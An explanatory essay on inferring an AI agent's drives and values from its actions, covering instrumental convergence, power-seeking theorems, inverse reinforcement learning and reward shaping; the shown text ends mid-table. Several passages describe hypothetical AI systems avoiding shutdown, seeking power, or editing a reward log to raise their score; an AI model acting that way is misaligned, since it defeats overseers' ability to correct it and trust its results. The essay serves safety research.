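# Why an agent's drives show up in its behavior more clearly than its values do

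## Drives, values and constraints, and how they are inferred from actions

Inferring motives from behavior means working out what an agent wants from what it does. An agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of some result, such as a person, an animal or a piece of software. Psychologists and economists have long studied the problem in people. AI safety researchers, who try to keep AI systems from causing harm, study it because a system may behave well in training for any of several reasons, and the reason can affect what it does in situations its developers never tried. One hypothesis is that an observer can fairly easily see that an agent gathers resources or avoids interruption, but has much more difficulty seeing what the agent ultimately wants, what it would refuse to do, and how much of one good it would give up for another.

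Suppose a company asks an AI assistant to analyze ten years of sales records. Halfway through, the assistant asks the system administrator for a larger computing quota, the amount of processor time it may use. The administrator agrees, and the assistant finishes the job. Anyone who reads the log can see that the assistant sought computing power, but can't tell whether it wanted that power for this job, for later jobs, or as an end in itself. Nor can they tell whether it would have taken another team's quota if the administrator had refused, or how long a delay it would have accepted to save the company money.

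### Drives and values

A drive is a stable tendency to seek a certain kind of result, usually because that result serves many goals. A single request for quota is weak evidence of a drive, but a request on every large job is stronger evidence. A value is a standard by which an agent ranks outcomes or actions, as when the assistant ranks an accurate analysis above a quick one. When drives and values conflict, a priority determines which prevails. A trade-off weight is more exact than a priority because it specifies how much of one valued thing the agent will give up for a unit of another, such as minutes of delay per dollar saved. A constraint is a limit that the agent keeps to while it pursues its goal, such as a rule against touching other teams' allowances. A constraint binds when it changes what the agent does and is slack otherwise. Because the administrator granted the request, the assistant's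 rule about other teams, if it has one, was slack throughout.

An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps bring about something else, while a final goal (some writers say "terminal") is something it seeks for its own sake. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* gives the examples of getting into a car, which people mostly do to be somewhere else, and eating chocolate, which they do because they enjoy it.

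The word "drive" owes much of its place in this discussion to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence, used it for "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted" in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. Such systems, on this account, will tend to

- model their own operation and improve themselves;
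- clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes;
- behave more and more like the rational agents of economic theory;
- protect the utility function from modification, and whatever measures it from corruption;
- protect themselves from harm;
- acquire resources and use them efficiently.

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argued for the last two with the example of a robot that cares only about chess. If someone switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by its own standard. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the reasoning to computing power, which the robot needs to run its algorithms, and to money, which would buy it chess books and tutors. The assistant's request for quota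 is a modest example of the same drive for resources.

How far the list applies is open to dispute. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space for which its programmers defined it. Resisting the off switch is not a move in chess, so the program cannot consider it. That seems right for an ordinary chess engine, but the objection has less force against the assistant, because the company included "ask for more quota" in its available actions. The objection is perhaps best taken as a condition on Omohundro's argument: an agent can show a drive only if its available actions include a way to act on it.

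In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) raised a different objection, that the word "drive" is short and evocative but misleading, because it suggests an inner tug that willpower may sometimes resist. Nobody would say that a typical person has a drive to fill out tax returns, although filing them averts trouble that would interfere with most of the person's other goals. Without that suggestion, the word is still useful. The assistant can have a drive for computing power in the sense that it reliably seeks it, just as a sensible person reliably files taxes.

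### The same assistant in formal terms

Most formal work on the problem describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each possible next state. For the assistant, a state might consist of the records still to process and the quota it has. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. An action trace is the recorded sequence of the agent's states and actions, which is roughly what the administrator has in the log. A reward function represents what the agent wants by giving each state or action a score. In this example, the assistant's reward function gives 10 points for delivering the analysis and nothing for anything else.

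Expected future reward is the total reward that an agent can expect from a state onward. Theorists usually discount it, multiplying a reward that arrives *n* steps later by γⁿ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1, so that earlier rewards count for more. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the assistant needs six more steps on its present quota, but only three if it asks for more, including the step it takes to ask. Carrying on is then worth 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.31 points, and asking is worth 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. Asking is worth 1.98 points more, although the reward function gives no points for computing power.

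In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from rewards, the function that gives expected future reward has the unfortunate name "value function". Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) define a reward function as indicating what is good immediately and a value function as indicating what is good in the long run. Neither function describes an agent's values in the ordinary sense. The figure of 7.29 would rise if the company bought faster processors, but the assistant's standards would not change. A high "value" for states with plenty of quota is therefore not evidence that the assistant values quota.

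### From actions back to motives

*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behavior. This is the reverse of planning, which derives actions from a reward function. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates it as determining the reward function that an agent is optimizing, given measurements of its behavior over time and in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what it sensed, and a model of the environment. The administrator has much less information than this, with behavior from only one job and, at most, a rough idea of what else the assistant could have done.

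Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, defined the problem mathematically. A reward function is a candidate if the observed policy is optimal for it, meaning that the agent could not expect more future reward by switching to a different action in any state. Two of their three algorithms assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in states it never reached. The third uses only a finite set of traces. In every case there are many candidates, and the behavior alone does not determine which to choose. Ng and Russell therefore used a rule of thumb, preferring the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

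Bayesian methods keep all the candidates and weigh them. The observer starts with a degree of belief in each possible motive, asks how probable the observed action would be if the agent had that motive, and shifts belief toward the motives that made the action probable. To do this the observer needs some view of how reliably the agent picks good actions. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the probability of action *a* in state *s*, for an agent with reward function *R*, follows

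P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α · Q*(s, a, R))

where Q* is the expected future reward from taking *a* and acting optimally afterward, and α expresses confidence in the agent's skill. With α at zero the agent chooses at random. As α grows, it almost always takes the best action.

Suppose α is 1 and the administrator starts with three equally credible hypotheses. The first is that the assistant wants only to deliver the analysis and gains 1.98 points by asking. The second is that it hoards, meaning it wants quota for its own sake and scores 0.22 points for each step it holds the extra allowance. Discounted over an infinite future, this also totals 1.98 points. The third is that it is thrifty with company resources and loses 1.98 points by asking.

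| Hypothesis | Probability of a request | Belief at the start | After one request | After three, on similar jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the job done | 0.88 | 33% | 47% | 49.9% |
| Hoards quota | 0.88 | 33% | 47% | 49.9% |
| Is thrifty | 0.12 | 33% | 6% | 0.1% |

The administrator's confidence that the assistant seeks computing power, for whatever reason, rises from 67 percent to 94 percent and then to 99.9 percent. But the administrator has learned nothing about whether the power is a means or an end. This exact tie depends on the numbers chosen for the example. With other numbers, the requests would favor one explanation, but that evidence would be only as good as the administrator's guesses about the sizes of the rewards. A request made after the assistant had delivered the analysis would be far more informative, because only an assistant that wants computing power for its own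 sake would gain from it. Amin and Singh (2016) make the general point in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an experimenter who can choose new environments can rule out reward functions that fit the behavior seen in a single environment.

Goals can be easy to read, and people read them in one another all the time. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, showed people animations of agents moving through simple mazes toward objects, and compared their judgments about the agents' goals with those of a Bayesian model. The model slightly penalizes each step, so agents tend to take short routes and an observer can infer the destination from the route. It predicted people's judgments well. But the maze makes the inference easier, because it contains only a few things to want and the observer can see all of them.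 A kitchen, which Baker and colleagues mention in passing, is closer to the assistant's case. A head chef who plans to make a frittata may send a cook for two raw eggs, but the same request would fit a plan to make a soufflé just as well.

### Presence, status and weight

When people discuss what an AI system "wants", they tend to conflate three questions: whether it has a particular aim, whether that aim is a means or an end, and how much the aim weighs against other things. They can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to the others.

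Persistence is the best behavioral sign that an agent has an aim. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting* describes an agent that keeps reorienting toward the same target whatever obstacles come up. If the administrator refuses the assistant's request, and the assistant then asks a colleague and later looks for idle machines, that is good evidence of an aim. A single request might only be a step in a procedure the assistant copied.

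Behavior doesn't always show whether a drive is present, however. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, examine a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, which calls behavior goal-directed to the extent that one can predict it by assuming the agent is optimizing for the goal. A mouse that heads for the cheese at every fork in a maze scores high, and one that wanders scores low. But if there is no cheese, wandering is as good a strategy as any, so the mouse's behavior no longer shows whether it wants cheese. It is also unclear how broadly to describe the goal, which might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, but their examples don't seem to require so strong a conclusion. An administrator who correctly predicts that the assistant will look for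 idle machines has learned something about it, however coarse the description. The example without cheese does show that a drive can go undetected when the agent's surroundings give it no way to act on that drive.

Psychologists disagree about a related question, whether naming a motive explains anything. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, object to explanations by broad motives such as a need for competence, and want psychologists to specify the processes underlying them. A reply, *Motivational constructs real causally powerful*, compares positing such motives to positing genes or protons. The same worry applies to the assistant, since "It asked for quota because it has a drive for quota" explains nothing until the drive predicts some further action.

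An agent's persistence in pursuing something does not show whether it wants that thing as a means or as an end. Bostrom observes that humans often seem to place some final value on their own survival. An AI system whose designers gave it no such value would still, under a fairly wide range of conditions, have reason to stay in operation, because it could then do more to achieve its future goal. The human and the AI system would act alike when threatened. Knowing how developers trained a system may not help much either. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that quite different motivations, from an intrinsic pursuit of reward to an almost arbitrary long-term goal, all lead to behavior that training favors.

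An agent shows how much weight it gives something by what it gives up to get it. The assistant used one step to make its request, which suggests that the extra quota was worth at least a step of its time. If the quota is only a means, however, its weight comes from the job. Arbital warns that anyone who adds up instrumental values may count the same good twice. Here, the 1.98 points are already part of what the analysis is worth, and they disappear once the assistant has delivered it. Constraints also make weights harder to infer. An assistant that never touches another team's allowance may be following a rule, or it may give other teams' needs a heavy weight and have met no job important enough to outweigh them.

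### The hypothesis in testable form

The hypothesis is that an observer can identify the kind of intermediate aim an agent pursues more reliably than its final goal, its limits or its trade-off weights, given the same record of its actions. Testing this requires agents whose goals, limits and weights are already known, and the simplest way to get them is for the experimenter to build them. Observers study identical traces, and the experimenter counts how often they identify each property correctly. If they identify final goals as often as intermediate aims, the hypothesis fails for agents of that kind.

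It is easy to bias such a test by accident. If nearly all capable agents seek resources, an observer can say that this one does without reading the trace, and will nearly always be right. Bostrom's claim is of this kind, since it concerns what one could predict about a superintelligent system while knowing virtually nothing about its final goals. A drive can therefore be predictable without being visible in behavior. So the experimenter has to include agents that lack the drive, like the thrifty assistant, and give credit only for what observers learn from the trace beyond what they would have guessed without it. The answers about drives and final goals also have to be about equally specific. "Resources" is a broad category, and observers might do quite well on final goals too if they only had to say whether the goal involved sales records.

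## Why different goals lead to the same intermediate steps

Omohundro's chess robot would seek resources to help it play chess, and agents with very different goals would also have reason to seek them. Writers on AI call this instrumental convergence. Bostrom defined a convergent instrumental value as one that, if attained, would make an agent more likely to succeed "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values.

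People mostly discuss instrumental convergence as a prediction about future AI systems, but it also makes motives harder to infer from actions. The more goals an action serves, the less an observer can learn from it about which of them the agent has.

### What one observation is worth

Suppose an agent has one of four equally likely goals: winning at chess, cataloging the stars, curing malaria or making steel. When it can gather resources such as money or computing power, it does so 88, 90, 90 or 92 percent of the time, depending on the goal. An aimless agent does so 10 percent of the time. These figures are invented for the example.

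Suppose an observer sees the agent gather resources once. By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses shift by the ratio of the event's probabilities under each. Gathering resources has an average probability of 90 percent under the four goals and 10 percent under "aimless", so the odds shift 9 to 1 in favor of "goal-directed". An observer who began at even odds is now 90 percent confident that the agent has a goal. Among the four goals, the probability of the likeliest, steel, rises from 25 percent to 0.92 / (0.88 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.92), or 25.6 percent.

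| Goal | Chance of gathering resources | Belief at the start | After one observation | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 88% | 25% | 24.4% | 19.7% |
| Stars | 90% | 25% | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| Malaria | 90% | 25% | 25.0% | 24.7% |
| Steel | 92% | 25% | 25.6% | 30.8% |

After ten independent observations, the odds that the agent is goal-directed have grown by a factor of about 3.5 billion. The odds between steel and chess, the two goals that differ most, are only (0.92/0.88)¹⁰, or about 1.56 to 1. Even that overstates the evidence, because real observations are seldom independent. If the assistant from the earlier example asks for quota on ten similar jobs, all ten requests may come from one line in its instructions.

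Now suppose someone offers the agent either an iron mine or a data center. An agent that wants steel would take the mine 90 percent of the time, while one that wants to win at chess would take it 10 percent of the time. If the agent takes the mine, this one choice moves the odds between the two goals to 9 to 1 in favor of steel. It would take 50 observations of resource-gathering to move them as far.

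By the same arithmetic, passing up resources reveals more about an agent's goal than gathering them does. An agent with the chess goal has a 12 percent chance of passing up resources, and one with the steel goal has an 8 percent chance. One refusal therefore shifts the odds between them by 1.5 to 1 toward chess, nearly as much as ten acts of gathering shift them toward steel. But a refusal also shifts the odds 9 to 1 toward "aimless", so it helps only an observer who is already sure that the agent has a goal. The goals are also nearly tied only when the agent's actions are described coarsely. The chess robot would buy chess books, and an agent working on malaria would probably buy laboratory equipment. Gathering general-purpose resources, such as money and computing power, reveals the least about an agent's goal.

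### The counting argument

Several theorists have tried to prove that most goals favor the same intermediate steps. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that, in certain Markov decision processes, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) explains the result using Pac-Man and extends it to agents that are far from optimal.

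Pac-Man stands at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. A utility function replaces the game's usual score and assigns 10, 5 and 0 to the three possible endings. Pac-Man heads for the ending with the highest number. There are six ways to assign the numbers.

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
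| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Pac-Man survives in four of the six cases. Turner and Tadepalli call the full set of reshuffled versions of a utility function its orbit. Most utility functions favor survival, in their sense, if in every orbit at least *n* times as many versions favor survival as favor death. Here *n* is 2. The 2021 result used an *n* of 1, so "most" there allows an even split.

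In these results, an agent seeks "power" when it moves to states with a high average optimal value. A state's optimal value is the future reward the agent can expect if it acts optimally from there on, and the average is over a wide range of reward functions. Averaged over the six rows, going left is worth 5 points, while going right is worth 8.33 because Pac-Man can take the better of the two fruits.

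Turning a count of utility functions into a probability requires an assumption about how likely each one is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's goals should treat every reshuffling as equally likely. Pac-Man then survives with probability 2/3, or 9/10 if there are nine fruits to choose from instead of two.

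Turner and Tadepalli's extension rests on a property they call retargetability. A decision procedure has settings, such as a utility function, that one can reshuffle. The procedure is retargetable from death to survival if, for every setting that sends Pac-Man to the ghost, some reshuffling sends him to the fruit. If each such setting has *n* reshufflings that do this, and no two settings ever lead to the same reshuffled version, it follows by counting that every orbit contains at least *n* times as many settings for survival as for death. A procedure that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, but many others are, including some that learn. One example is a simple learning algorithm that tries the five possible opening moves in the game Montezuma's Revenge, estimates their rewards and settles on the best. The reward functions that lead it to a move other than "down" outnumber those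 that lead it to "down" by at least four to one.

In that example, the result also depends on whether one reshuffles rewards for opening moves or rewards for where the player ends up. Suppose the player dies unless the first move is "down". If the rewards are for opening moves, most reward functions still favor something other than "down", because there are four alternatives. If the rewards are for where the player ends up, most favor "down", because a living player can reach more places. A claim that most goals favor a certain step is therefore incomplete unless it specifies what the goals are about.

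Pac-Man's escape rules out the two rows in which death scores highest, but a spectator can't tell whether he prefers cherry or apple until he turns toward one of them. The escape doesn't even show that he has a preference. One of the retargetable procedures ignores utility and picks among the three endings at random, and it also survives two times in three. For an observer choosing between that procedure and a utility maximizer with unknown tastes, a single escape is no evidence either way. The 9 to 1 ratio in the earlier example came entirely from the assumption that aimless agents rarely gather resources. When aimless behavior often produces the same result as a drive, the drive is as hard to infer as a goal. Repetition helps, as it did with the assistant, because a Pac-Man who tossed a coin at every turn would survive ten such forks in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

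### From useful to pursued

The theorems concern what would serve an agent's goals. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) separates the claim that something would serve an agent's goals ("Goal Realization") from the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue it ("Goal Pursuit"). Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if guaranteed to get away with it, because of other values such as fairness and the welfare of others. Agents usually have several goals and won't always sacrifice the rest to advance one.

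Thorstad mainly targets the argument that AI systems will seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which requires a much stronger premise than either of these. But the distinction also matters for inferring an agent's motives. Probabilities as close as 88 and 92 percent are plausible when an agent can get resources just by asking. When it can get them only by making someone else worse off, the probabilities are likely to differ more, and its choice is then better evidence of what it values. The assistant's request to the administrator was uninformative partly because it required so little sacrifice from anyone.

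Thorstad also objects that the theorems leave out the people who design AI systems. Developers don't draw reward functions at random, so a result about most reward functions doesn't directly show what real systems will do. Choosing a safe reward function might be very hard, but Thorstad points out that this needs its own argument. Developers' choices also give an observer evidence about a system's goals. Someone who knows that a company built its assistant to analyze sales records has good reason to think that it wants to do so, even without watching it.

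According to Thorstad, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has found that, if one assumes little about the designers, Goal Pursuit holds only for preserving options, preserving current goals, and leaving less of the future to chance, and not for acquiring power. "Power-seeking" may therefore be too strong a name for these convergent steps. For example, an assistant that saves a copy of a file before changing it is keeping its options open, but few people would call that seeking power.

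Tarsney defends a qualified version of the claim about power. The earlier theorems generally assume an agent that maximizes a discounted sum of rewards, or one whose developers trained it to do so. Tarsney's agent maximizes expected utility over the outcomes of a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events with at least three possible outcomes. A goal is convergent, roughly, if an agent with a randomly generated utility function would be more likely than not to pursue it. Power meets this condition under several definitions, to different degrees. However, Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal, including power, can be used to rank all the options an agent might face.

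Suppose the assistant can have either faster processors or access to the company's email archive. Each makes possible some things that the other doesn't, and it may be impossible to say which gives the assistant more power without knowing its goal. This limits what anyone can predict from convergence, but it also means that the assistant's choice will depend on its goal and so provide evidence about it. Tarsney thinks convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. An agent that could bring about almost any outcome is well placed whatever it wants, so an attempt to reach that position would reveal very little about what the agent meant to do afterward.

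How an agent gathers resources can still provide clues to its values. Thorstad describes an early model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares in which a superintelligent agent divides resources among the regions of a universe and tries to maximize the sum of its utilities for them. The agent is willing to drain a region it is indifferent to, and it prefers to drain any region whose resources would bring it more utility elsewhere. Agents with very different values would all drain regions, but they would spare different ones, so the regions an agent left alone would be some evidence of what it cared about.

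### Goals that fit the same training

In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to apply the theorems to trained agents. They assume that an agent learns a goal in training, and that this goal is equally likely to be any of those for which its behavior in training was optimal. When the agent meets a new situation, such as one where somebody may shut it down, the best action can be quite different for different goals in this set, so an observer generally can't predict what the agent will do. Under these assumptions, however, the observer can still predict that it will tend to avoid shutdown, because most of these goals require it to keep running. This is close to the hypothesis that an agent's drives show up in its behavior more clearly than its values do.

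The weak point is the assumption that all the goals are equally likely. One agent learned to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner. Its behavior was optimal for getting cheese, for reaching the corner, and for countless other goals that match those two in the training mazes but differ arbitrarily elsewhere. Few people would expect the agent to have one of the arbitrary goals, even though they make up nearly the whole set. Turner has a deeper doubt, which Turner and Tadepalli mention in a footnote. Rewards determine how the network changes during training, but this doesn't ensure that the finished network will pursue reward, or optimize any reward function, in situations unlike those in training.

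### How training makes different motives look alike

Convergence explains why agents that already have goals take similar steps. Training can also make agents behave alike, because it acts directly only on behavior. *Physics of RL*, a post that models training mathematically, starts from the behavioral selection model. In its simplest form, this model is the hypothesis that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever patterns of thought accompany high reward.

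A system learning to write code might earn reward for each test its code passes, plus a score from another AI model that grades the work. Its goal might be to pass the tests and score well with the grader, to get reward for its own sake, to remain in use after training, or to advance some unrelated long-term project, which it can do only if the developers deploy it. If the system is competent and understands its situation, it writes much the same code whichever goal it has.

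Because the code is much the same whichever motive produces it, training reinforces the different motives about equally. Which one a system ends up with then depends on other factors, such as how easily a network can represent it and what earlier training on human text has already made likely. A simple count favors long-term projects, because there are vastly more possible projects than ways of wanting reward. But an agent with a long-term project has to work out each time why earning reward will help, and training may favor motives that need less reasoning.

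Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that a desire for reward is only one of a family of simple motives that fit training as well as any motive can. The post calls it "far from certain" that systems will develop any of these motives. Developers have countermeasures such as inoculation prompting, which changes the training instructions so that following them earns close to the full reward.

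Motives that produce the same behavior throughout training can produce different behavior later. Suppose the coding system wants a high number in the log file where its developers record rewards. As long as it can raise the number only by passing tests, nobody can tell it from systems with other motives. If it gains permission to edit the file, it will change the number directly. Developers can also test for such differences by credibly offering high reward for doing something harmful. A system that wants reward will accept, while one that wants to remain in use will decline because it expects the developers to retrain any system that accepts. This test can't distinguish a system that is protecting its position from one that objects to the harm, since both decline.

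### Habits that serve no goal

Reinforcement learning can also spread a trait that does nothing to earn reward. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, describes how. If *z* is 1 for outputs that show the trait and 0 for the rest, and *w* is the weight that selection gives each output, scaled to average 1, then the trait's share changes in one round by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)

provided that selection is the only thing at work. Suppose half of a model's answers include a request for more computing power, and that these tend to be the better answers, so training gives them a weight of 1.2 against 0.8 for the others. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.1, and the share of answers with a request rises from 50 to 60 percent. The result is the same whether the requests helped to produce the better answers or merely accompanied them.

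*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation. The researchers used a standard reinforcement learning method to train a simple policy, essentially a table of prompts and possible actions. Only an action's hidden quality affected its reward. They then gave the actions a trait correlated with quality, positively in some runs and negatively in others, and kept the reward function the same. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the Price equation tracked the changes very closely. The trait could not spread if no available action displayed it. These results are hardly surprising in such a simple setting, and they don't show how often traits spread this way in large models.

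Still, the mechanism makes drives harder to interpret. Someone who watches the finished model request computing power on job after job will correctly report a stable tendency to seek it. But the requests may serve no further goal, and computing power may not be a goal in itself either. The example with four goals left out this possibility. A habit acquired in training could also make resource-gathering 90 percent likely, in which case even ten observations would not show that the agent was pursuing one of the four goals.

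Whether training produces narrow habits or general motives may depend on how varied it is. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, a system can approach each task either by reasoning about what will earn reward or by using skills specific to that kind of task. Both approaches improve with practice, and some of the improvement carries over to similar tasks. Reasoning about reward can help with almost any task, so each new kind of task gives it more practice, while a specific skill gains much less. In the simulations, reward-seeking could take over even when it was very rare at first, as long as training was varied enough. The rarer it was, the more variety it needed. This result requires reasoning about reward to be an advantage on average and to carry over at least as well as the specific skills do. *Physics of RL* suggests that a similar analysis could apply to power-seeking as a means to other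 ends. It also notes that some of the model's assumptions are unrealistic, including that improving the specific skills for a task doesn't improve performance on it through reward-seeking.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to replace qualitative arguments of this kind with measurements. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning setups. An approach like this could help identify motives because it uses evidence from training. Knowing which pressure made requests for computing power common gives a clue to their purpose that the requests alone don't provide.

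Evidence that real training produces reward-seekers is mixed. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in training followed the grader more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model with versions available from before and after reinforcement learning. That was a training-course project on a single model, so it hardly refutes the original result, but it suggests the result may not hold for every model. Both studies had to create a conflict between the grader and everyone else because the same answer usually satisfies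 both.

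## What a complete record of behavior leaves open about the reward behind it

The administrator who saw the assistant ask for quota had only a log. Suppose instead that an observer knows the assistant's entire policy, how the environment responds to each action, and how steeply the assistant discounts the future. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of this kind would determine it. Reward functions usually aren't identifiable, even when the agent never makes a mistake.

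A reward function that gives the assistant 3 points at every step, whatever it does, fits its behavior perfectly. Every policy earns the same total, so every policy is optimal, including the assistant's. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call this case pathological and describe another. An observer who knows the single best action in each state can write a reward function that gives a positive number for that action and 0 for any other. An agent with this reward function wants to do exactly what it already does. Neither reward function is a plausible account of what the assistant wants, but both fit its behavior. Fitting the behavior is therefore a weak test, and more sensible-looking candidates pass it too.

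### The key and the door

People who train reinforcement learning systems often add extra rewards to help the systems learn, a practice known as reward shaping. This can produce unintended behavior. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described an agent that was learning to ride a bicycle toward a goal but rode in a loop instead, because it could collect the extra reward again on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. The designer gives each state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential. For every move from *s* to a next state *s′*, the designer then adds

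γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward, where γ is the discount rate. However the designer chooses the potentials, the optimal policies stay the same. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number is also safe. Any other change may alter the optimal policy, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment. Ng, Harada and Russell were concerned with training, but their theorem also describes reward functions that an observer can't tell apart.

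An agent stands in a corridor with a key at its feet and a locked door nearby. It takes one step to pick up the key, one to walk to the door and one to enter the room, where the task ends. Rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 for each step after the first. Reward A gives 10 points for entering the room and nothing for anything else. Reward B gives 9 points for taking the key and 0 for entering the room. It also subtracts 1 point for each later step the agent stays in the corridor holding the key, and 10 points for putting the key down.

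| Plan while the door is locked | Total under A | Total under B |
|---|---|---|
| Take the key, walk to the door, enter | 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 | 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 |
| The same, but wait one step on the way | 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29 | 9 − 0.9 − 0.81 = 7.29 |
| Take the key and put it down again | 0 | 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 |
| Take the key and hold it forever | 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Leave the key alone | 0 | 0 |

The totals match because B is a shaped version of A. The potential is 10 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including after the task ends. Taking the key therefore adds 0.9 × 10 − 0, or 9 points. Holding it for a step adds 0.9 × 10 − 10, or −1, and putting it down subtracts 10. Entering with the key also subtracts 10, which cancels the 10 points that A gives for entering.

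The same cancellation happens for any choice of potentials. Shaping adds a state's potential when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. After discounting, the two amounts are equal, so only the potential of the starting state remains. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that shaping therefore adds the same constant to the total of every policy from a given start. Here the constant is 0, because the agent starts without the key. Single moves around a loop can still have rewards, such as the 9 points for taking the key, but no agent can increase its total shaping reward by repeating the loop.

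Suppose someone unlocks the door. Under A, walking straight in earns 10 × 0.9, or 9 points, while fetching the key first earns 8.1. Under B, walking straight in earns nothing and fetching the key still earns 8.1. So A's agent walks in and B's agent still fetches the key, although the two behaved identically while the door was locked.

The difference arises because B gives 0 points for entering without the key. An exactly shaped version of A would give 10, and an agent with that reward function would walk straight in as well. The record cannot show whether 10 or 0 is correct, because no agent could enter without the key while the door was locked. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of this result. If some actions have different effects in a new environment than in an old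 one, then for any expected rewards you choose for those actions in the new environment, some reward function has exactly those values and still fits the agent's behavior in the old environment. In the corridor, the action whose effect has changed is trying the door without the key, so the record would fit just as well if entering that way lost the agent 50 points or earned it 100. The proof relies on letting the reward for an action depend on where the action leads.

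The exactly shaped version of B ranks all complete plans just as A does and only awards the points at different times, so placing points on the key doesn't by itself mean that the agent wants the key for its own sake. B is a different motive because it gives nothing for entering without the key. An observer who sees only the locked door can be certain that the agent will go for the key, but can't know whether it would still do so if the door were open.

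### What an agent's mistakes reveal

The reward behind an optimal agent's behavior is in some ways harder to infer than the reward behind a noisily rational agent's, which favors better actions but sometimes takes worse ones. The optimal agent's behavior shows which action is best in each state but not by how much. It also avoids many states, and Skalse and colleagues note that the rewards there could be almost anything that wouldn't make it worthwhile for the agent to go there. A noisily rational agent eventually tries everything within its reach. The more reward a mistake would lose, the less often the agent makes it, so how often it takes each action carries information about the size of rewards. These frequencies also rule out the constant reward function, unless the agent chooses at random.

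Even so, the reward function remains ambiguous. Cao and colleagues studied a noisily rational agent that gets a small bonus for keeping its choices varied. It takes action *a* in state *s* with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / β)

where Q(s, a) is the expected future reward from taking *a*, and V(s) is the expected future reward from *s* before the agent has chosen. Q consists of the immediate reward for the action plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

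reward(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

The term β log π(a|s) comes from the record. It is 0 for an action the agent always takes and becomes more negative as the action gets rarer. β measures how random the agent is, so it plays the opposite role to α in Ramachandran and Amir's formula. V(s) is what the agent can expect from its current state. E[V(s′)] is the average of what it can expect from the states the action may lead to, and γ discounts that average by one step.

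The problem is that the record doesn't contain V. Cao and colleagues proved that an observer can assign any numbers to V, and for each assignment exactly one reward function produces the observed behavior. Suppose β is 1 and the assistant asks for quota 88 percent of the time and carries on without asking 12 percent of the time. For simplicity, let V be 0 in the present state and in the state the assistant reaches by carrying on.

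| Assumed V once it has the quota | Reward for asking | Reward for carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.13 | −2.12 |
| 2.21 | −2.12 | −2.12 |
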